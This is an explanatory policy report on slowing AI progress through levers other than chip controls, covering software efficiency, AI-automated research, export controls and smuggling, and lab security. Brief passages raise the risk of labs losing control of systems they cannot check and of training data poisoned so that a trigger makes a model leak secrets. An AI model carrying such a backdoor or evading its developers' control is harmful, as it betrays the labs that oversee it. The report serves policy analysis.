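# Policy levers on AI acceleration that do not depend on controlling chips

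## How software speeds up AI progress and where policy can act on it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from more computing power and from software that makes better use of the computing power companies already have. AI systems now do a growing share of the work on that software. They write code, run experiments and prepare training material for their successor models.

Governments that want to influence the pace of AI have mostly used chip controls, which are rules on who may buy, import or use advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical goods that only a few firms can make. Policy can also reach better training methods, which are ideas, and finished models, which are files. The levers for doing so include security rules, limits on copying, review of publications, reporting duties and waiting periods, and each acts on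 a different part of the process.

### Doing more with the same chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. A company trains the model by having computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the weights to improve the model's performance. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

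Better algorithms can bring about that fall, as when language models moved from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. So can better data: companies filter out poor text and add synthetic text that other models have written. New training methods count as well, among them the ones behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers often combine hardware and software in a single quantity:

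effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. A lab that buys no new chips can therefore do at the end of the year what would have taken a cluster 2.8 times as large at the start. The study's 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between about 1.8 and 5.3 times.

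*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that figure beside two similar estimates, with halving times of six and seven and a half months. The six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. But the 2024 study covered only pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training. Ho's more recent best guess, which includes the later phases, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. At that rate the compute requirement halves every 3.6 months, and after a year the fixed cluster does the work of one ten times its size.

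This estimate is very uncertain. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, or a halving time of between twelve months and about nine weeks, and Ho admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. Progress is hard to measure because companies often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks, the standard tests of capability, stop being informative once models score near the top. Some of the statistical models also falsely assume that every lab has equally good software at any given time.

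The causes of these gains are also disputed, which matters for policy. One possible cause is data, including distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. If data explains most of the progress, access to a strong model's outputs is very valuable.

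The other candidate is scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed key innovations one at a time in small experiments, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remaining gain appeared only as they added compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold with thirty times as much compute. Their experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so applying the result to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. If it holds, a stolen or published method is much less useful to a lab without the chips to exploit it, and chip controls also slow software progress.

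### The feedback loop

Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, use their newest models in their own research, often before any public release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice, drawing on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Models write code for experiments, monitor training runs, fix bugs, filter data and grade other models' answers. One lab employee had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments in which future models could learn by trial and error, far more than one person could have built without them. This internal use creates a feedback loop, because better data and more experiments produce a better model, which the lab's staff then use in the next round of research.

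This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". Others apply it to any loop in which models help build better models, which is the sense used here.

In the standard models, the returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI systems do all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips support more or better AI researchers. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, so each successive doubling of efficiency takes less time; when *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

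Epoch AI's Ho thinks these estimates err in two directions. They assume software progress of only about 3 times a year, which understates *r*, but they also attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs, which overstates it. Ho expects the need for compute to hold the loop back, but still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a single year. The difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results may also slow the loop. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that it would limit even millions of virtual researchers.

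### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to Anthropic's post, the share was under 1% in February. Claude works under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the rise is more informative than the exact level.

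OpenAI instead measures how much its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The agents still needed human direction. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

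In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. These accounts could both be true if progress would have slowed without AI help as the problems got harder. The October account was based on measurements, though, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

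How much researchers use AI is a poor guide to how much it speeds up their work. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, applied several economic models to the eightfold figure. In each of them, a researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic was more cautious, saying in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The same month, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change of slope in the public record of algorithmic improvements, and called this "somewhat of a puzzle".

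In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI research automation probably accounted for most of the increase. This is the best outside evidence so far of an actual speed-up, but it covers only one company. There is still little data on the industry as a whole. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the existing data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how labs work, and proposes tracking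 measures such as the split of research spending between machines and people.

### What policy can reach besides chips

Seven inputs to this process lie within reach of policy without any restriction on chips.

| Input | What it provides | Levers | Whom they mainly slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model, ready to run on suitable computers | Security against theft | Followers |
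| Algorithmic secrets | More capability from the same computing power | Security against theft and leaks | Followers |
| Model outputs | Training material for distillation | Limits on distillation | Followers |
| Published ideas | Methods that anyone can use | Review before publication | Followers, and the leader a little |
| People | Know-how that nobody has written down | Rules on hiring and movement | Followers, and the leader a little |
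| Permission to use models internally | AI labour for research | Reporting, approval, waiting periods | The leader |
| Incentives | Reasons for managers to hurry or hold back | Whistleblower protection, liability | The leader |

Levers on weights, secrets, outputs, publications and people work by keeping knowledge from spreading. The lab that made a discovery still has it, so these levers mostly slow the labs behind it. Restricting distillation is the clearest example, because distillation lets a follower reach a known level of capability with fewer resources but, as Ho notes, does not take anyone beyond the best existing model.

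Followers seem to have a lot to lose from tighter secrecy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked at models that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to catch up falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Its method cannot separate borrowed knowledge from independent invention, so the figure does not measure what tighter secrecy would achieve.

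To slow the leader, a government has to regulate whether a new model may be used for research inside the lab, under what conditions, and how soon after training. Reporting doesn't slow anyone by itself, but it helps a government judge when an approval rule or a waiting period might be worth its drawbacks.

Competition affects both groups of levers. Toner and colleagues expect rivalry to push labs to automate as fast as they can, even where the developers dislike the effects. A leader whose rivals are far behind can more easily slow down, but it can also use its lead to pull further ahead out of public view. Measures against followers may therefore help or hurt, depending on what constrains the leader.

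### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some employees of frontier labs asked for such tools in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the first wave of signatures, and the count was 1,324 when the blogger Willison (2026) quoted the letter a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The letter asks the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It seeks the means to carry out a slowdown later and, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not call for one now.

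The letter offers little argument. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, supplied one and tested it in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper breaks the case into three claims: that frontier labs are close to fully automating their research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good answer.

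Fist and colleagues find some empirical support for the claim about automation. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, has been doubling roughly every seven months. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. In a simple METR forecast, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. This evidence doesn't show how much faster capabilities would grow if AI research were automated. When they wrote in August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up.

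The claim about risk rests on qualitative argument. Dangerous capabilities might arrive faster than defences against them, labs might lose control of systems they no longer have time to check, and a company whose internal models are far stronger than those available to outsiders might gain too much power. Fist and colleagues call these risks plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate on present evidence.

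Their view of pacing depends on what the word means, and they consider the letter vague. They propose that the government specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. They also see a political reason to prepare, because a frightened public might otherwise get a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centres.

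OpenAI's experience suggests that the part about where resources go is essential. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total amount of training hardly changed.

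## Chip controls as the standard of comparison

Anyone with access to a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it almost for free, which isn't possible with a chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave this argument the form policy researchers now use in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though they name T. Hwang (2018) as one of the first to recognize it.

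### Why chips are easy to govern

Large training runs need thousands of chips working together, and such a cluster is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking. The building can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't reveal what the chips inside are computing, and a determined builder might put one underground.

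Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever has a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Copies of a published method, however, keep circulating after the author takes the original down. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas they have no good unit for talent. And very few firms make the most advanced chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They rated the other inputs to AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

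| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to quantify | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Trained models rate high on only one property, which is that few companies can make the best ones. That matters for levers aimed at frontier labs, even though models are hard to detect and count. Sastry and colleagues also list algorithmic progress as one limit on what controlling computing power can achieve.

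### Export rules and smuggling

The US was already restricting chips when that paper appeared. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced controls on advanced chips, which it expanded a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and in November 2026 repealed most of it, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

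BIS also relaxed its policy on some sales to China. It used to presume that it would refuse a licence, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case for chips below certain limits. One limit is a score of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 falls below that limit. Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025.

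Chinese companies can't avoid the rules by taking delivery in another country. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains June 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply them anywhere outside the United States. But Chinese firms operating inside the United States may buy the same chips without a licence, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British security think tank BISI. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned firms in the US had then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

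Many more chips have reached China through smuggling than under the H200 licences. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI used two methods. One starts from public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false reports and undetected cases. The other starts from the number of vendors selling smuggled chips and the size of their deals. The results overlap substantially, but the top of the range is more than five times the bottom.

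Customs records are also consistent with chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a higher figure in *No Red Flags*. They say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which would be on the order of a million chips at the H100's power draw.

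In the usual smuggling route, a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China, according to *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) covers the largest prosecution so far, over a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers. A contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in October 2026, while the company's co-founder denies the charges. The contractor admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The same month, federal authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The US Department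 of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries, but no court has yet tested these allegations.

Chips are much harder to count once they have left the factory. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. The US government asked Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, and so relied on the seller to check its own customer. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. It later said that it had located substantially all of the missing chips in further warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald notes that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. BISI notes that smugglers can also defeat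 inspections by putting replica servers in the racks and sending the real ones elsewhere.

Megaspeed paid about $34,000 a chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 74,000 chips. Even if each chip were equivalent to two H100s, that would be less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, so most smuggling has probably not led to a case of this kind.

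### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips that are outside China. Megaspeed put many of its servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. This was generally legal until November 2026, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

The amount of computing power China rents is even less certain than the amount of hardware smuggled. The South China Morning Post put it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is wide because cloud providers don't publish who their customers are. The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power available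 to rent.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this route, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster explain that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 570 chips, each at the January limit of 21,000 TPP, would reach that threshold. An operator can't stay below it by dividing the work among linked data centres, and the rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later. Data centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters now also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in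 the US.

The rule is too new to have an enforcement record. It depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers, and companies like Megaspeed show how hard it can be to tell who is behind an order. Still, the operator can switch off rented access, which gives regulators an advantage they don't have with smuggled hardware.

Despite these leaks, the controls seem to have kept China short of chips. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Adding the median smuggling estimate would bring the share to about 8%. Domestic production doesn't fill the gap either. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total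 computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

### What chip controls cannot reach

Export controls limit how many chips a country can get, but not how well its labs use the ones they already have. China's legally obtained chips, including those made domestically, were equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Improvements in training methods let Chinese labs do more with those chips.

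*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) made a broader version of this point when reasoning models were new. Regulators had assumed that capabilities came from larger and larger pre-training runs, which they could follow by tracking chips and energy. If progress came from other methods, more companies might reach the frontier in ways that regulators weren't watching. This is a stronger objection to rules based on the size of a training run, such as the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, than to limits on the total number of chips, because reasoning models also need chips, both in training and every time they answer.

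Export controls also do not stop ideas from spreading. A lab in China can read a paper from California the day it comes out, even if it lacks the chips to benefit fully from it.

For anyone who wants to slow AI research automation, the biggest gap in chip controls is labs that hold their chips lawfully. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and about half of the 2025 total went to research and training. OpenAI alone had more than China's entire lawful stock, and no export rule restricts what it does with those chips at home. Labs also have room to grow, since most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

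The policy debate mostly treats chip controls as a tool against China. Fist and colleagues recommend closing the gaps in the controls to extend the US lead, and they propose separate measures for the risks of automated research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate and describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, neither of which would slow recursive self-improvement inside an American lab.

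### Five questions for judging a lever

Chip controls are a useful yardstick for the alternatives because they combine unusually favourable conditions with a real enforcement record. Five questions make the comparison possible:

1. **Can a breach be seen?** Someone outside the offending organisation has to be able to notice, preferably before the breach has paid off.
2. **Can the regulated thing be counted?** A threshold needs a unit that the regulator and the company can both measure.
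3. **Can it be withheld?** The regulator needs a way to keep it from people who aren't supposed to have it.
4. **How many parties must be watched?** A small agency can follow a few large firms much more closely than thousands of small ones.
5. **How quickly can the rule be evaded?** A rule that takes years to get round can be worth having even if it eventually fails.

Breaches of chip controls are often discovered late. The mismatch in the Malaysian trade data appears only after the servers have moved, and an illegal rental looks much like a legal one from outside the data centre.

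The main advantage of chips as a target for controls is that they can be counted. Analysts can estimate worldwide sales from company and customs records, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can set a threshold in total processing performance (TPP) that an engineer can check. Counts become unreliable once chips are resold, and even more so for tracking who uses the chips rather than who owns them.

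A government can withhold a new chip by refusing an export licence, and it can cut off rented computing capacity by requiring the operator to stop serving the customer. But it has no practical way to recover a chip already running in a Chinese data centre.

Chip controls require monitoring a handful of designers and manufacturers at the top of the supply chain, and resellers, freight brokers, shell companies and cloud operators in many countries further down. The November rule increases the number of companies whose customers must also be monitored.

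A smuggler can set up a new front company quickly, and renting chips abroad remained a legal way round the controls for four years. Replacing the supply is much slower because it requires a chip industry that can match Nvidia and TSMC, which China has not managed to build since the controls began in 2022. A country can therefore evade the controls easily to get a few thousand chips, but it would struggle to get the millions it would need to match the American labs.

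## Security for model weights and algorithmic secrets

Chip controls do not stop someone from copying a finished model's weights or finding out how a lab trained it. Labs need security to prevent both, and weights and training methods are very different things to protect.

A model's weights are a very large file on a lab's servers. A thief who copies the file can run the model immediately on suitable computers, without doing any research. Algorithmic secrets are the lab's unpublished methods, which exist in code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories. Someone who steals a method still has to train a model, but can use the method in every model they train afterward.

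*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. A rival who had learned the technique before its publication would have gained a better way to train each later generation, but would have needed computing power, data and engineers to benefit from it. Weights are therefore useful to more thieves, though secrets may be worth more to a thief who already runs a capable lab.

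The size of the file makes weights easier to protect. Take a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte. The file is about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the lab lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold it, a complete copy takes:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 100 days

The cap allows ordinary use, since 10 gigabytes holds well over a billion words of text. It gives the security team more than three months to notice the leak, and it makes the stolen model older by the time the thief can use it. Fist and colleagues estimate that the US leads China in AI capabilities by about eight months. A Chinese lab that started copying on the day training ended would have the model after a little over three months, so it would still gain nearly five months.

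The calculation assumes that the thief has to use the network, but a terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a phone, which someone could carry out. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would also shorten the copying to 50 days, usually with some loss of quality.

The bandwidth cap does not protect a training recipe. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but 50,000 lines of 50 characters each take up only 2.5 megabytes, which would pass through the capped connection in about 22 seconds. Many valuable ideas are much shorter. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

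### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a lab and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Most discussion of lab security uses these levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
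| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

The staffing and budget in the third row are for the syndicate. An insider has far less of both but starts with access. The most capable states can mount Level 4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a lab with a valuable model should expect to face one. RAND words its Level 5 claim more cautiously than the others, writing that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

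At Level 5, the most sensitive material sits on machines with no connection to the outside world, in hardened rooms shielded to block stray electronic signals. Staff need government clearance or an equivalent check. The lab uses system software with mathematically proven security properties and buys equipment for different projects from separate suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't expose everything. According to SecurityWeek, the 2024 report said it was "currently not feasible" to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that some of the necessary measures might take five years, including hardware that keeps weights encrypted except while the chip is using them.

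METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found commitments on weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. OpenAI's policy, for instance, requires appropriate security controls during development for any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold. These are general promises to act, and they provide little evidence of how well the defences work.

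Outside assessments of AI companies' security in 2026 are unfavourable. Fist and colleagues write that the companies can't currently prevent well-resourced state attackers from taking their weights, which puts them below Level 4 of RAND's benchmark, and that no commercial AI data centre is close to Level 5. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also consider the industry's defences probably insufficient against states. They point out that labs use their strongest models internally for months before release, so the most valuable weights to steal belong to models the public hasn't heard of. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops. RAND's benchmark rules that out from Level 2 upwards.

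Outsiders based these assessments on general knowledge of the industry, not on audits, because labs have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses.

### How secrets leak

In 2026 RAND extended the scale to algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts which attacks were feasible for which attackers. They also added six attack routes to the original 38, mostly because people can reveal a secret just by talking. The ratings are the judgements of a small group and don't measure how often each kind of leak happens.

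**Intrusion.** Hackers can enter through an unpatched program, a stolen password or a badly configured server. The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords and configuration mistakes. Breaking into an employee's laptop is usually only the first step toward stealing weights, but the laptop may already hold algorithmic secrets.

**Insiders.** A foreign agency can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The experts worried more about human sources than about any other threat. Former employees are also a risk because they remember what they learned. Rules on staff who change employers raise separate problems.

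AI labs build on open-source software that anyone can contribute to, and an attacker can hide malicious code in a package that researchers download. The experts thought attackers at every level could do this. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it takes physical access or a position in the manufacturing chain.

An employee may accidentally give away an idea in conversation at a conference or over dinner. Security software has nothing to detect, because nobody has broken into anything.

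The AI tools that speed up research can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show researchers material from projects they aren't cleared for. An attacker might also tamper with training data so that a certain trigger makes a model pass on secrets.

Developers cannot keep some secrets once a product is on sale. Competitors could see that reasoning models work through a problem before answering, even if they didn't know how to train one. No amount of security around the weights prevents distillation.

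### The cost to research

The main defence for secrets is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only what their part requires. At Level 2 this is an informal habit of not sharing sensitive research beyond the teams that need it, and it imposes little burden. At Level 3 the lab labels its documents by sensitivity, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices and removable drives from AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to notice the difference at Level 3.

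Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works. At Level 4, staff need approval for where they work remotely, follow strict rules on foreign travel and must report certain relationships. The lab also plants false documents to trace leaks. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and may require living quarters on site. Nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is awkward in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

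The level 4 benchmark also rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. A frontier lab can run its own models locally, but it would have to apply the compartments to them too. An agent that can read only one project's code is less useful than one that can read everything, so strict security could slow the automation of AI research. No one has published measurements of this effect.

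The experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures are worth it, though most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. People with an intelligence background tended to consider shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were worth the money.

A lab can reduce the burden of security by choosing different levels for different assets, such as Level 4 for weights and Level 2 for methods. This is a sensible compromise if a stolen model is the main worry, but it leaves the methods vulnerable to any competent criminal group. Protecting only a few important methods is also difficult, because the most valuable ideas aren't always the easiest to guard. Labs can also start early on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and background checks, without yet restricting anyone's daily work.

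### What the law can do

US law has two main criminal offences for cases like these, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. For theft of trade secrets, a prosecutor must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it had economic value because others didn't know it. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knowingly took it, intending to benefit someone other than the owner and intending or knowing that this would harm the owner. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. Neither offence covers a competitor who discovers the same method independently.

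The case of Linwei Ding tested both. Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. At a megabyte per page, a generous estimate, they would total about 2 gigabytes, well under the daily cap described above. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

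In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each offence, the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The defence had argued there was no evidence that he intended to use the files for his company or for the Chinese government (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that in late 2023 he wanted to make money from it. Ding had copied the files months earlier, and Chhabria also found it very hard to infer his intentions in April from what he did in September or October,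 according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

The theft convictions stood. Each carries up to ten years in prison, compared with fifteen for espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing.

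This is a weak deterrent. The sentence came more than three years after the last upload and was a small fraction of the maximum. The case also shows how hard it is to prove espionage when the thief is an entrepreneur who hopes to sell to a foreign state later. Someone who leaves the country before being arrested may never face trial.

Sanctions can reach people and companies abroad. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes another case from February, when the government first used a 2022 law that allows sanctions specifically for the theft of intellectual property. Sanctions make it harder to profit from stolen technology in international business, but whoever has the technology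 keeps the knowledge.

The US also briefly restricted exports of model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exempted weights that a developer had already published.

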